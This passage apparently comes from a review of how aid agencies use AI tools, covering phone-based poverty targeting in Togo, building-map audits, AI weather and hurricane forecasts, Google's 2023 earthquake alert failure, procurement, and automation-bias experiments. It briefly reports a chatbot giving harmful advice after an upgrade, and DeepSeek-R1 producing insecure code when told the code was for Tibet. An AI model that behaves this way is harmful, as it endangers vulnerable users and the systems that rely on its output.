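| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers (the programme's first rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Poorest occupations | 59% | 48% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |
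| Index of household assets | 70% | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty score | no data | 40% |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37% |

The methods in the last three rows required a full social registry, which Togo did not have and could not have built in time. One of them, a proxy means test, estimates a household's consumption from facts that are easier to observe, such as what it owns. The phone model made 9 to 35 per cent more exclusion errors than these three methods in the national simulation. It made 4 to 21 per cent fewer than the geographic options the government was considering, across the two settings. The second comparison is fairer because the geographic options were feasible. Even so, the best feasible method for the rural programme missed more than half of the people it was meant to find.

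The rural figures rely on a weaker measure of poverty than the national ones. Interviewers could not measure consumption over the phone, so the researchers used a proxy means test as the true level of poverty, though it captures only about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption. They also trained the phone model on the same test. If the test misjudged a certain kind of household, the model would learn the error and the evaluation would count it as correct. In the national simulation, which used measured consumption, the phone model's lead over choosing the poorest cantons was only two percentage points, compared with 14 in the rural evaluation. Aiken and colleagues attribute the difference to geography, which separates rich from poor better across a whole country than within its poorest areas. The phone model's advantage grew again when they restricted the simulation to rural households,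 which gives their explanation some support. But the different measures of poverty may account for part of the difference.

The comparison also covers only people with phones. Among them, the researchers found that the model was not systematically more likely to exclude women or particular ethnic groups, but a check on the model's scores cannot detect exclusion that happens before scoring. The programme registered and paid people by phone, and in rural Togo 71 per cent of men but only 33 per cent of women owned one in 2018–2019. Of the 245,454 subscribers who tried to register, only 176,517 succeeded, after an average of four attempts.

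### Buildings missing from the map

After a disaster, agencies often estimate damage by laying a map of the flooding or earthquake shaking over a map of buildings. If a village isn't on the building map, its estimated damage is zero. Local building records are often missing, so agencies may turn to global datasets, including some that software generated from satellite images.

Gevaert, Buunk and van den Homberg (2024), in *Auditing geospatial datasets for biases*, checked four datasets of mapped buildings in Tanzania and the Philippines: Google Open Buildings, Microsoft's building footprints, Overture Maps and the volunteer-made OpenStreetMap. They counted the real buildings that each dataset left out and the buildings it included that did not exist. They also tested for *equality of opportunity*, meaning that a real building is equally likely to appear on the map whether it is in a rich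 or a poor area, in a town or in the countryside.

All four datasets were less accurate than the researchers had expected. OpenStreetMap and Google's dataset, limited to buildings detected with a confidence above 0.7, had the best balance between the two kinds of error, and Google's was more consistent across areas. Equality of opportunity was lowest between urban and rural areas. In Tanzania, OpenStreetMap and Overture also scored particularly low on this measure between areas of different wealth and population density.

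Suppose a map contains 90 per cent of the buildings in a town and 60 per cent of those in the surrounding villages. If a cyclone destroys 1,000 buildings in each, the estimate will be 900 for the town and 600 for the villages, and aid based on these estimates will give the town 50 per cent more help for the same loss. An agency that knew both percentages could correct the estimates by dividing by them. But it could not use percentages from another country, because Gevaert and colleagues found that the biases differed between the two countries as well as between datasets.

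Comparing maps with each other is a cheaper check. *Uncovering large inconsistencies between machine learning derived gridded settlement datasets* compares settlement maps from Google, Meta and Microsoft across 44 African countries. Where two maps disagree about whether people live somewhere, at least one must be wrong, so an agency can use the disagreements to decide where to send surveyors. Agreement is weaker evidence that the maps are right, because software working from similar images may miss the same kinds of houses.

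### Record heat and the form of a forecast

Weather models trained on past data now often have better average accuracy than older models that solve physical equations, but disaster agencies care more about record-breaking days. These days are a natural test of how a model handles distribution shift because, by definition, its training data contains no value that extreme for that place and time of year.

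Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, compared forecasts from three AI models, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, with HRES, the most detailed single forecast from the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The AI models' training data ended in 2017. The researchers collected every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the 1979–2017 record for that location and calendar month. In 2020 alone there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though one heatwave can set records at many neighbouring locations.

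Across all days, most of the AI models were more accurate than HRES. For record-breaking events, HRES was more accurate at almost every lead time, with the largest advantage in forecasts for the next few days. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their intensity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the old record was broken, as if the forecasts were loosely capped. The three AI models also tended to be wrong about the same events, perhaps because they were trained on the same data, so their agreement is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

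Testing only on record-breaking days can be misleading, since a model that predicted a record every day would score well. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on cases in which the forecast exceeded the record, and HRES again performed better.

Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) object in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* that the comparison mixes two kinds of forecast. The AI models in Zhang's test were trained to minimise squared error, and the forecast that minimises it is the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 36 or 42 degrees and the record is 40, that forecast is 39, which is below the record despite a 50 per cent chance of breaking it. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it forecasts either 36 or 42 and sometimes predicts a record.

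Wessel and colleagues instead compared *ensembles*, sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes. They tested two AI ensembles, WeatherGen and WeatherNext2, against the European Centre's physics-based one on heat over land in 2022. They counted a record as missed if it was hotter than every forecast in the set.

| Ensemble | Heat records missed entirely |
|---|---|
| Physical model, raw | 39–45% |
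| Physical model, statistically corrected | 9–16% |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% |

The ranges cover different lead times. Three and a half days before 19 July 2022, every member of the physical ensemble forecast too low a temperature for London that day. Statistical correction, which most weather services apply before they issue a forecast, closes the gap in missed records but produces false alarms. At a lead time of three days, only 72 records occurred for every 100 that the corrected forecasts implied, compared with about 97 for WeatherNext2 and 148 for the uncorrected physical ensemble.

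The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest because they tested different kinds of forecast. A single-value forecast from the type of AI model Zhang and colleagues tested tends to understate the most dangerous weather, while probabilities from a newer AI ensemble may give a better warning than the physical model would. A disaster agency therefore needs to know which model produced its forecast and whether the forecast is a single value or a set of probabilities. Wessel and colleagues tested only heat, and in only one year, so there are no AI ensemble results yet to compare with Zhang's on record cold and wind. Physics World reports that Zhang's team is now testing probabilistic models too.

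### The 2023 earthquakes in Türkiye

Google's earthquake alerts use the motion sensors in Android phones. When many stationary phones detect the first, fast-moving wave, a server estimates the earthquake's location and magnitude and warns people before the slower, more destructive wave arrives. Light shaking triggers a "BeAware" notification. For strong shaking, a "TakeAction" alert fills the screen and makes a loud noise, even if the phone is on silent.

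Early on 6 February 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck southern Türkiye. Google's Android alert system estimated its magnitude at 4.9, according to Thubron's *Google admits Android alert failure during 2023 Turkey earthquake*. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so the system underestimated the energy released by a factor of more than 20,000. More than ten million people were within 158 kilometres of the epicentre, but only 469 users received a TakeAction alert, Eastern Eye reported. More than 55,000 people died in the disaster. For the second large earthquake that day, the system sent 8,158 TakeAction alerts and fewer than four million of the milder kind, according to The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed*.

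These figures come from an analysis that Google's own researchers published in 2025 with *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues). When they reran the earthquake through updated algorithms, the simulation sent the strongest alert to as many as ten million people. This is good evidence that the software was at fault rather than the phones, but weaker evidence of how the system would perform in the next great earthquake, because the engineers already knew what had gone wrong in this one. Google had told the BBC in 2023 that the system "worked well", and for two years the public had no measurement to check that claim against.

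*Android Earthquake Alerts* (Stogaitis, 2025) reports that the median error of the system's first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years. But a median can hide rare, large errors. The system had detected more than 18,000 earthquakes, so an error of 2.9 on the deadliest of them would barely change the median.

The system performed well in a later earthquake in Türkiye, of magnitude 6.2, in April 2025. Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* that it detected the earthquake in 5.31 seconds and alerted more than 16 million users, with 90 per cent true positives and 99 per cent precision. But the 2023 earthquake released about 250 times as much energy, and the system failed to recognise how large it was.

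Google also surveys users about the alerts. More than 1.5 million people have responded, and 85 per cent called the alerts "very helpful", as did 79 per cent of those who received an alert but felt no shaking. The questionnaire comes with the alert, so the millions who should have had a warning in February 2023 and got none could not answer it. This gap matters more than the approval rating in earthquake-prone countries that have no seismic network as a backup.

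### Hurricane forecasts and their scores

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) issues a forecast every six hours for each tropical storm in the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific, and scores all of them at the end of the season. Its forecasters reconstruct each storm's actual path and strength from the available observations and measure how far off every forecast was, up to five days ahead. They also calculate *skill*, which allows for the fact that some storms are easier to predict:

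skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For a storm's path, the baseline is a simple model that knows only how past storms behaved and how the current one is moving.

The NHC first used AI-based models in real-time operations in the 2025 season. Its Q&A, published by the National Weather Service, describes thorough testing with outside partners before any AI tool influenced a decision. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results. The table shows the average error in the predicted position of Atlantic storms, in nautical miles (one is 1.85 kilometres), for the official forecast, Google DeepMind's AI model and the main US physical model, GFS. All three are compared on the same set of forecasts.

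| Hours ahead | Forecasts scored | Official | DeepMind | GFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 170 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 46.0 |
| 48 | 135 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 78.9 |
| 72 | 103 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 128.6 |
| 96 | 78 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 221.3 |
| 120 | 59 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 362.3 |

At 48 hours the baseline error was 191 nautical miles, which gives the official forecast a skill of 74 per cent and DeepMind's 78 per cent. In the Atlantic, DeepMind's lead had disappeared by the fifth day. In the eastern Pacific, its lead was largest at long range, with DeepMind's error averaging 87.3 nautical miles at five days against 111.9 for the official forecast.

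The results for wind speed were less one-sided. In the Atlantic, DeepMind and the official forecasters were close two days ahead, with errors of 12.3 and 13.1 knots respectively, but in the eastern Pacific the official forecast was better at every lead time. A model that predicts a storm's path well may still predict its strength poorly, and strength determines how much of a town has to evacuate. The European Centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks better than its physical model in 2025 but showed practically no skill in predicting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

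This is an unusually clear success for an AI tool used in emergencies, and it seems to be continuing. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reported in September, citing figures from a former NHC branch chief, that DeepMind's model was again outperforming the official track forecasts in both ocean basins. Official verification of the 2026 season is still to come.

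Some caution is needed with the 2025 figures. DeepMind's model was not available for the first two Atlantic storms or the first five in the eastern Pacific, so the 135 forecasts in the 48-hour row come from about eleven storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to have similar errors. The official column also contains some of DeepMind's information, because the forecasters had begun to use the AI models as guidance, so the table does not compare people and software separately. On average, the forecasters would have done better at short range by copying DeepMind's track. But they could not have known that in June, when the model had no record in live operations, and the NHC notes that output from some AI systems did not always arrive in time.

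Hurricane forecasting also has better data than most crisis work. Over the past five years, the NHC's track forecasts were more accurate when US coastal watches and warnings were in force. Cangialosi and colleagues believe this is because of the extra observations collected in those cases, including from flights into the storm. An island may get a worse forecast from the same model if no aircraft fly into the storm approaching it.

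The main difference between storm forecasts and aid lists is that forecasters can compare a forecast with the actual storm within five days, whether or not anybody acted on it. An aid agency has to survey households to find its model's errors, because a household wrongly scored as comfortable looks the same in its files as one that really is comfortable.

### When surveys go out of date

Togo's phone model depended on such a survey, for which researchers interviewed 8,915 subscribers in September 2020, shortly before the rural payments began. When they tested a model or phone records about 18 months out of date, accuracy fell by 4 to 6 per cent and precision (the share of selected people who were poor) by 10 to 14 per cent. These losses were nearly as large as the model's advantage over geographic targeting, which needs no phone data.

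Up-to-date surveys were scarce even before recent cuts in aid. Aiken and colleagues noted in 2022 that only half of the poorest countries had completed a census in the previous ten years. The uncertainty over the hunger-monitoring system FEWS NET, which Haas described in 2025, threatens data of the same kind. If survey teams stopped work, phone records and satellite images would keep arriving and a model could still produce a poverty score for every subscriber, but the scores would reflect how phone use and poverty were related at the time of the last survey.

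Without new survey data, an agency also can't tell whether its model has become less accurate. Suppose it trains a model on four-fifths of a 2024 survey and tests it on the remaining fifth. Repeating the test in 2026 with the same data will give the same result, however much prices, jobs and phone habits have changed. A new survey of a few hundred randomly chosen households would reveal the decline in accuracy, even if it was too small to retrain the model. An agency with little money for fieldwork might therefore do better to spend it on checking an old model than on buying a new one.

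### Tool errors and human decisions

These studies measured the tools' errors but not whether officials relied on the tools too much. Coston and colleagues showed what would happen if officials distributed masks by device counts alone. They named public bodies that used the data but did not trace what any official did with it. A health department that knew the neighbourhoods where many older people live may have corrected for the gap in the data.

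In some of these systems, nobody could accept or reject the output before it took effect. Google's server sent its alerts automatically. In Togo, the score determined which registered subscribers were eligible, so a wrong score could lead to a refusal even if no official trusted the model. The government made the relevant decision earlier, when it chose the method, and it had reason to think the alternatives were worse.

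Hurricane forecasters issue their forecasts after seeing the model's output, and the National Hurricane Center publishes both their errors and the model's. But average errors don't show whether the forecasters followed the model. An official forecast close to DeepMind's track may mean that the forecaster deferred to the model, or that she reached the same conclusion from satellite images. To tell which, someone would have to record her forecast before she saw the model's.

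## Interviews and surveys: why organisations adopt and trust these tools

Most aid agencies have no published error figures for the tools on offer, whereas hurricane forecasters can use such figures to choose a model. Researchers have asked managers and field staff why they adopt the aid tools anyway and what they think of them.

### Reasons for adopting a tool

Speed matters most when staff have more information than they can read. *Impact of artificial intelligence-driven big data analytics culture on agility and resilience* (Dubey, Bryde and colleagues, 2022) began with interviews in 2017 with 17 senior managers of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), all of whom had worked on relief after the 2015 Nepal earthquake and floods in Chennai, India. The managers largely agreed that software helped them interpret tweets and Facebook posts quickly and get aid to affected areas sooner. A logistics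 expert interviewed for *Enhancing Coordination and Decision Making in Humanitarian Logistics Through Artificial Intelligence* (Pantiris, Pallis and colleagues, 2025) was part of a team trying out a newer tool, language models that turn written reports into structured data. The expert said the models worked "like a charm" but had obvious shortcomings.

Lack of money makes labour-saving tools attractive but also hard to afford. The United States shut down its aid agency, USAID, in 2025, and relief organisations across the sector lost funding. *Reinventing Humanitarian Aid Procurement for the Age of AI* (Coppi, 2026), a study for the digital-rights group Access Now based on 70 interviews, reports that these organisations now depend more on technology companies for support. But senior managers told Coppi that new tools need a large investment upfront and that their added value is unclear. DEEP,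 a shared platform for analysing crisis reports that dated back to the Nepal earthquake, closed in 2025 for lack of funds. Under these conditions, the tools most likely to spread are free or come with software an agency already has, whatever the quality of their data.

Donors also influence which tools organisations adopt. Even a small NGO may go through dozens of audits a year, and Coppi describes IT systems that prioritise donor reporting over performance. A tool that records how it ranked each household is useful in an audit even if the ranking is wrong. Some donors also require biometric identification, such as fingerprint checks. But the experts in Pantiris and colleagues' study said some donors hesitate to fund AI because they doubt its usefulness.

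Numbers can also look more objective than a colleague's opinion. Behl, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who work in humanitarian supply chains for *Grass is always dark(er) on the other side*, and concluded that organisations often follow AI without oversight when they overestimate its objectivity. One respondent said that many AI systems process large amounts of data faster and more accurately than people, but warned that they could displace human judgement where a decision requires empathy or knowledge of the context.

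Past savings are persuasive because they are concrete. For example, another agency can easily understand, and perhaps reproduce, the time savings that the World Food Programme reports in Afghanistan. A manager can measure planning time with a calendar but needs a survey to find out whether the plan matched people's needs. Claims about future savings have less evidence behind them, and Coppi calls those made about new tools mostly unsubstantiated.

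### Self-reported benefits in 171 NGOs

After their interviews, Dubey and colleagues ran a survey to test whether AI improves relief work. They started with a list of 1,340 NGOs and used web searches to identify 640 that were already using new technologies in several countries. Between July and November 2019, 171 of these replied, with one manager answering for each. The survey is out of date on the technology because it predates the language models that aid workers use today.

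Managers who reported more use of AI-driven analysis also reported more agility (speed and flexibility) and more resilience (the ability to cope with disruption and restore supplies). The researchers did not compare these answers with delivery records. They measured agility by asking managers how far they agreed that their organisation responds quickly to disaster areas. They measured performance with statements such as that AI helps the organisation improve coordination and avoid waste, which a manager whose teams coordinate well for other reasons cannot answer accurately.

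When one person answers every question, two scores can also rise together even if the things they describe are unrelated. Suppose a manager's score for AI use is the true level plus some general optimism about her organisation, and her score for agility is the true agility plus the same optimism. If the true levels are unrelated to each other and to optimism, and vary equally, then

correlation between the scores = V(optimism) / (V(true level) + V(optimism))

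Here V is again the variance. If optimism accounts for 60 per cent of the variation in each score, the correlation is 0.6 even if AI has made nobody faster. Dubey and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between AI use and agility, but this match does not prove that optimism produced their result. They tested statistically for this kind of bias and found little sign of it, though they acknowledge that no survey can remove it completely.

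Their results for performance are harder to explain. NGOs that reported more AI use tended to report worse performance (a correlation of −0.39), but the link is positive (0.57) in the statistical model, which adjusts for other factors. Such a reversal is possible, but the paper's discussion treats the positive figure as confirmation and does not address the negative one. General optimism cannot explain the negative correlation either, since optimism would push it up.

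The survey also has no comparison group, because Dubey and colleagues invited only NGOs that were already using new technologies. A stronger test would compare similar disasters with and without the tool, looking at how long the first deliveries took or how far the tonnage delivered fell short of the need surveyors measured on the ground.

The respondents tended to agree that original data were hard to get and that inadequate data sometimes misled relief operations. Agility and resilience were less strongly linked to performance where these problems were greater. This finding also rests on the managers' own impressions, but it suggests that a faster response achieves less when it is based on poor information.

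Later researchers have treated the survey as firmer evidence than it is. Pantiris and colleagues cite it as showing that AI "strongly enhances" agility and resilience in humanitarian supply chains. The impressions of 171 managers in 2019 thus became part of the published case for adopting AI in 2025, and agencies that look for research before buying a tool will find that case.

### Worries about biased and incomplete data

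To study AI's harmful effects, Behl and colleagues interviewed 35 people, mostly from Asia and Europe, between October and December 2024. They organised the answers with the belief-action-outcome framework. In this framework, an organisation and the society around it shape workers' beliefs, those beliefs shape what workers do, and workers' combined actions produce the organisation's results. For example, a planner whose head office describes a forecast as objective may come to believe it, stop phoning the districts, and send food to the wrong place. The researchers found five themes and assigned each to a part of the framework.

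| Theme | Part of the framework | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools that analyse tweets and images | Belief | Biased or incomplete data lead to misinformation, surveillance and less empathy |
| Loss of human judgement | Action | Organisations follow recommendations without critical review |
| Humanitarian goals and efficiency | Outcome | Rigid use of AI delays aid or overlooks vulnerable groups |
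| Partnerships and networking | Action | Automated matching and digital platforms replace personal relationships |
| Knowledge within organisations | Belief and outcome | Staff without data skills leave tools unused or apply them wrongly |

The theme about tweets and images is the most relevant to overreliance. In Behl and colleagues' summary, relying on outputs from biased or incomplete data reinforced respondents' concerns about misinformation, surveillance and lost empathy. The published quotations support only part of this. One respondent said that biased algorithms might favour certain regions or groups when agencies allocate aid, and another said that AI is only as good as the data it receives. Two mentioned empathy. None of the quotations mentions misinformation or surveillance, so readers cannot check how respondents connected these concerns to reliance on such outputs. Other sources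 do document cases of surveillance harm.

The quotations also can't support everything they are used to show. They come from only 14 of the 35 respondents, and several appear under more than one theme. One man's remark that data-driven decisions cannot settle who should get scarce aid appears four times, as evidence on ethical reasoning, overuse of AI, flexibility and decision-making. A woman who began "I don't honestly have much idea" went on to say only that such tools were prominent in the AI field. Her answer is listed as evidence on biased algorithms in one table and on ethical reasoning in another. Another answer begins with "yes" and closely resembles a colleague's sentence about unfair distribution, so the interviewer may have suggested the idea.

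Behl and colleagues say that the themes emerged from the interviews. But the title of the theme about tweets and images is nearly the same as a statement in Dubey and colleagues' 2019 questionnaire, so at least some of the structure probably came from earlier research.

The researchers interviewed people they could easily reach and others those people recommended. This is a reasonable way to find out what worries exist, but it cannot show how common they are. The study also records what people believe, even where a theme is labelled "action". The researchers did not watch any planner accept or reject a recommendation, nor did they compare any recommendation with the true need. The interviews show that some people in relief work are familiar with the idea of overreliance on biased data.

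The framework can also lead to underreliance. Behl and colleagues argue that workers who distrust AI may delay acting on its recommendations or go back to manual methods, which may cause aid to arrive late or go to the wrong place.

### Unused tools and unofficial use

Some relief workers have never switched to digital tools. Pantiris and colleagues interviewed five experts with backgrounds in logistics, technology and research, for 30 to 40 minutes each, in October and November 2024. One described making decisions with "access to 10% of the information" and filling in the rest with assumptions and experience from other missions. Another said that relief organisations in general collect a lot of data but often lack the time or skills to use it, so they "still use a lot of pen and paper". Warehouse software and radio tags for tracking goods also go largely unused.

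The experts gave practical reasons why tools go unused, such as missing skills, unreliable electricity and internet, and experienced staff who prefer familiar methods. In an emergency, staff may follow established routine rather than a recommendation that takes time to interpret. The experts also worried that staff could trust outputs based on flawed data too much. The paper supports its account of unused tools with quotations but includes none in its passage on overconfidence. With only five experts, it can offer explanations for under-use but can't estimate how widespread it is.

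Surveys of the sector also suggest that formal adoption is slow. The most recent large survey Coppi cites was conducted in 2025 by Data Friendly Space, an organisation that helped create the DEEP platform. Of the 2,500 aid workers surveyed, 93 per cent said they had tried AI tools, but only 8 per cent of organisations had integrated AI. These figures are not directly comparable, because asking a chatbot one question counts as trying AI, whereas integrating it requires an organisation to change its systems. People interested in AI may also have been more likely to respond. Both figures could well be higher by now.

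Coppi's own interviews had similar findings. Most of the systems he mapped were still experiments or pilots, and organisations often gave only selected staff access. They used AI mainly to process text, write funding proposals, monitor projects, analyse data and find internal documents. Disaster and weather forecasting was more advanced because the teams already had suitable data and skills, but interviewees said organisations had yet to integrate the forecasts properly into their decisions.

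Training and policy lag behind individual use. Most of the organisations Coppi assessed seemed unsure how to regulate it. Some blocked certain tools or installed approved ones on work devices, but the most common response was a general policy with guidance, an awareness campaign and training. He also cites two other surveys on what holds organisations back. Respondents to one by the Centre for Humanitarian Action, a research institute in Berlin, mainly named data protection, lack of trust and doubts about reliability, and 81 per cent had ethical concerns about AI in aid work. In the other, by Sphere, which publishes standards for humanitarian aid, the most common answer was a lack of technical expertise.

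Many aid workers have concerns about AI, and many try it anyway. This fits Lee and See's distinction between trust and reliance. The surveys do not show how carefully people check its output.

More organisations probably under-use formal tools than overrely on them. An organisation that has not integrated a tool cannot overrely on it in its official decisions. But not all under-use is algorithm aversion. A planner may be right to ignore a forecast that leaves out the districts with broken phone masts. A handwritten plan can also hide missing data, because the assumptions used to fill in the unknown 90 per cent are just as invisible there as in a formal tool.

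The number of organisations using AI is also a poor guide to the number of people affected. Suppose 100 organisations work in a country and only eight have integrated AI, but those eight deliver 70 per cent of the food. A fault shared by their tools could then harm many of the families who rely on food aid.

Unofficial use makes the comparison even harder. An analyst might paste 40 field reports into a free chatbot and email the summary to her coordinator under her own name. If the summary left out the only report from a cut-off valley, the coordinator could easily miss the gap, because he would review it as a colleague's work and have no reason to check for the errors a language model makes. An official count would record this office as not using AI. Coppi adds that people who use AI on their own tend to choose free or cheap versions, which perform worse than expensive ones.

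### What a buyer can learn beforehand

Agencies can miss the chance to examine a tool's data before adopting it, because many tools arrive without a purchase. Coppi found that AI features mostly arrive through updates and add-ons to cloud software that organisations already use. Suppose an agency buys a program in 2024 to store household records, and a 2026 update adds a vulnerability score. The purchase file contains checks on data storage but none on the score. Unless someone reopens the file, nobody asks which households the score was designed for or when its data were collected.

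Procurement teams are poorly placed to ask questions about these tools. Coppi reports that they often lack staff and technical skills, spend much of their effort on administrative compliance, and select products largely on price. This approach works for blankets or trucks, which a buyer can inspect and which stay the same after delivery, but it is less suitable for software, which the seller can change every month.

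A 2023 dispute shows how an upgrade can introduce faults into a chatbot after an organisation has adopted it. According to Coppi, a start-up called X2AI first developed the chatbot as Karim, a prototype meant to support displaced young people in Lebanon. The company later renamed itself Cass and the chatbot Tessa, and the US National Eating Disorders Association adopted it for its helpline. Tessa initially followed fixed rules and gave only prewritten answers. After the company added generative AI, Tessa began giving users potentially harmful advice, and the association took it offline. Cass said that its contract allowed the upgrade, while the association said that it had not been told and would not have approved. The association could not have found this fault by testing the original chatbot, which did not yet have the generative feature.

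Some buyers assume that somebody else has checked the tool. Experts who had worked on technology contracts told Coppi about a box-ticking exercise in which each side trusts the other to assess the risks to human rights. Nobody is responsible for verifying that an assessment exists or is any good. Staff can then trust a tool without evidence. For example, a field planner may trust it because head office approved it, and head office may have approved it because the vendor publishes principles for responsible AI. Non-disclosure agreements make this worse. Even the largest agencies said that contracts and confidentiality terms made it hard to address risks from updates that went beyond the original purpose.

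A firm selling a chatbot to an aid agency may also have no information about the training data, because many products run on a large language model that another company trained. Coppi cites tests by the security company CrowdStrike on DeepSeek-R1, a language model from China that can write code. When the testers mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2 per cent of the results had severe security flaws, nearly one and a half times the baseline rate. CrowdStrike thought this was probably an unintended side effect of training the model to comply with Chinese rules. A buyer who tested the model on a neutral task would have missed the problem. Relief agencies should therefore test a tool with the place names, languages and political terms that their staff will use.

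Buyers can learn more about open projects. Signpost AI, a chatbot project led by the International Rescue Committee, publishes most of its code along with test reports and research plans. It answers only from sources its staff have approved, and people review the output. But it runs on language models from private companies, so the material it publishes doesn't include the original training data. For forecasting tools, the Centre for Humanitarian Data keeps a catalogue of predictive models and has a framework for peer review. The United Nations' computing centre offers UN agencies a protected environment for testing AI before they use it.

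Access Now campaigns on digital rights, and Coppi does not say how many of his 70 interviewees made each point. His account is therefore better evidence that these purchasing gaps exist than of how common they are. The Tessa dispute is easier to check because both sides gave their versions in public.

A buyer can still test a tool's output without access to its data. An office considering a poverty score could survey 200 randomly chosen households, including some in areas with no phone signal, and compare the results with the scores. This would reveal large errors in that place at that time. The office would have to repeat the test after a major update or a new disaster, and budget cuts make that difficult. It also needs to run the first test early, while it still has another way to do the work. Coppi notes that a technology provider has an incentive to start with open and accessible products,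 then close the system and raise prices once it dominates the market. By then, leaving may cost the office more than keeping a tool it no longer trusts.

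## Controlled experiments: how people respond to wrong advice

An agency that has tested a tool knows roughly how often the tool is wrong, but not how many of its errors staff will catch. Experimenters can measure how many errors people catch because they control which advice is wrong. In the usual design, a participant makes a judgement, receives advice, and may then revise the judgement. Suppose a volunteer marks a house in an aerial photograph as intact, the software marks it as destroyed, and she changes her answer. The experimenter knows the true state of the house, so he can tell whether her new answer is correct.

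For numerical estimates, researchers often calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A planner who first estimates 200 households in need, sees a forecast of 300 and settles on 250 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight would be the same if the true number were 150, so it measures how far she moved toward the forecast but not whether she was right to move.

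This design is poorly suited to studying omission errors, because participants cannot revise their answers in response to an alert they never received. Researchers study these errors by comparing people who have a tool with people who do the same task without one.

### Simulated flights with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports the classic comparison of this kind, which used a simple flight simulator. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives a fuller account with matching figures.

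Eighty students each completed eight flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their plane passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this group that the aid could make mistakes but the gauges and the map were always right.

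The aid failed to announce six of 100 events and gave a wrong recommendation on another six. The table shows the average number of correct responses. Some of the figures for these 12 events were calculated by subtraction.

| Type of event | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events with a wrong recommendation | 2.1 | about 6 |
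| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. They also followed 65 per cent of its wrong recommendations, although the correct readings were on the same screen. Only one student followed none of the six wrong recommendations, and 23 per cent followed all of them.

Over all 100 events in the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, people with the aid did better than people without it. Skitka and colleagues wrote in their abstract that the unaided group did better, which is true only of the events the aid got wrong. The aided group gained about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and lost about six on the aid's failures. The aid would therefore do more harm than good if a mistake during one of its failures were about twice as serious as a mistake on an ordinary event. It would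 also lose its advantage if it failed on about 20 per cent of events instead of 12 and people kept using it the same way. A flood could easily push a tool's failure rate that high, though staff might become more careful if they noticed.

The aided students relied on the aid too much even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average they guessed that it announced 81 per cent of events and that 82 per cent of its recommendations were right, when the true figure was 94 per cent for both. Students who felt they could leave responsibility for the gauges and the map to the aid made more omission errors (correlation 0.44) and more commission errors (correlation 0.66).

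Students who thought the aid gave more wrong recommendations made fewer errors. (Skitka describes the opposite relationship in her text, but the correlations in her table are negative.) Doubt may have led these students to check the gauges, or those who checked may have found more of the aid's mistakes.

Everyone in the experiment had perfect independent information, so the aided students made errors either because they didn't check the gauges and the map or because they followed the aid despite what those showed. Most crisis staff have far less information to check a tool against.

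In a later experiment by the same group, 144 students made similar errors. On average, participants missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong recommendations. Working in pairs made no difference.

### Pilots and a false fire alarm

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described a related trial with pilots, who may care more about the gauges than students flying a simulator for course credit. The pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The researchers programmed the alerting system to announce a false engine fire. Before the flight, they had reminded the pilots of five other indicators that could confirm a fire.

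Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine. Yet in a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. If the researchers had only surveyed the pilots, they would have concluded that pilots cross-check their alarms.

Aviation Today mentioned another experiment in which 75 per cent of crews with automatic sensing equipment shut down an engine, compared with 25 per cent of pilots with paper checklists.

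### Knowledge of AI in nine countries

The flight experiments predate modern AI and involved few people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples were representative of all adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only urban adults. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with advice from an algorithm or a human analyst.

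Horowitz and Kahn expected people who know nothing about AI to distrust it, and people who know a little to rely on it too much because they overestimate their understanding. They expected people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as is warranted. They based these predictions on the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own ability.

The results broadly fit this curve. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, those with a little more showed automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those with the most. Participants' responses also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI, and how competent the adviser was said to be.

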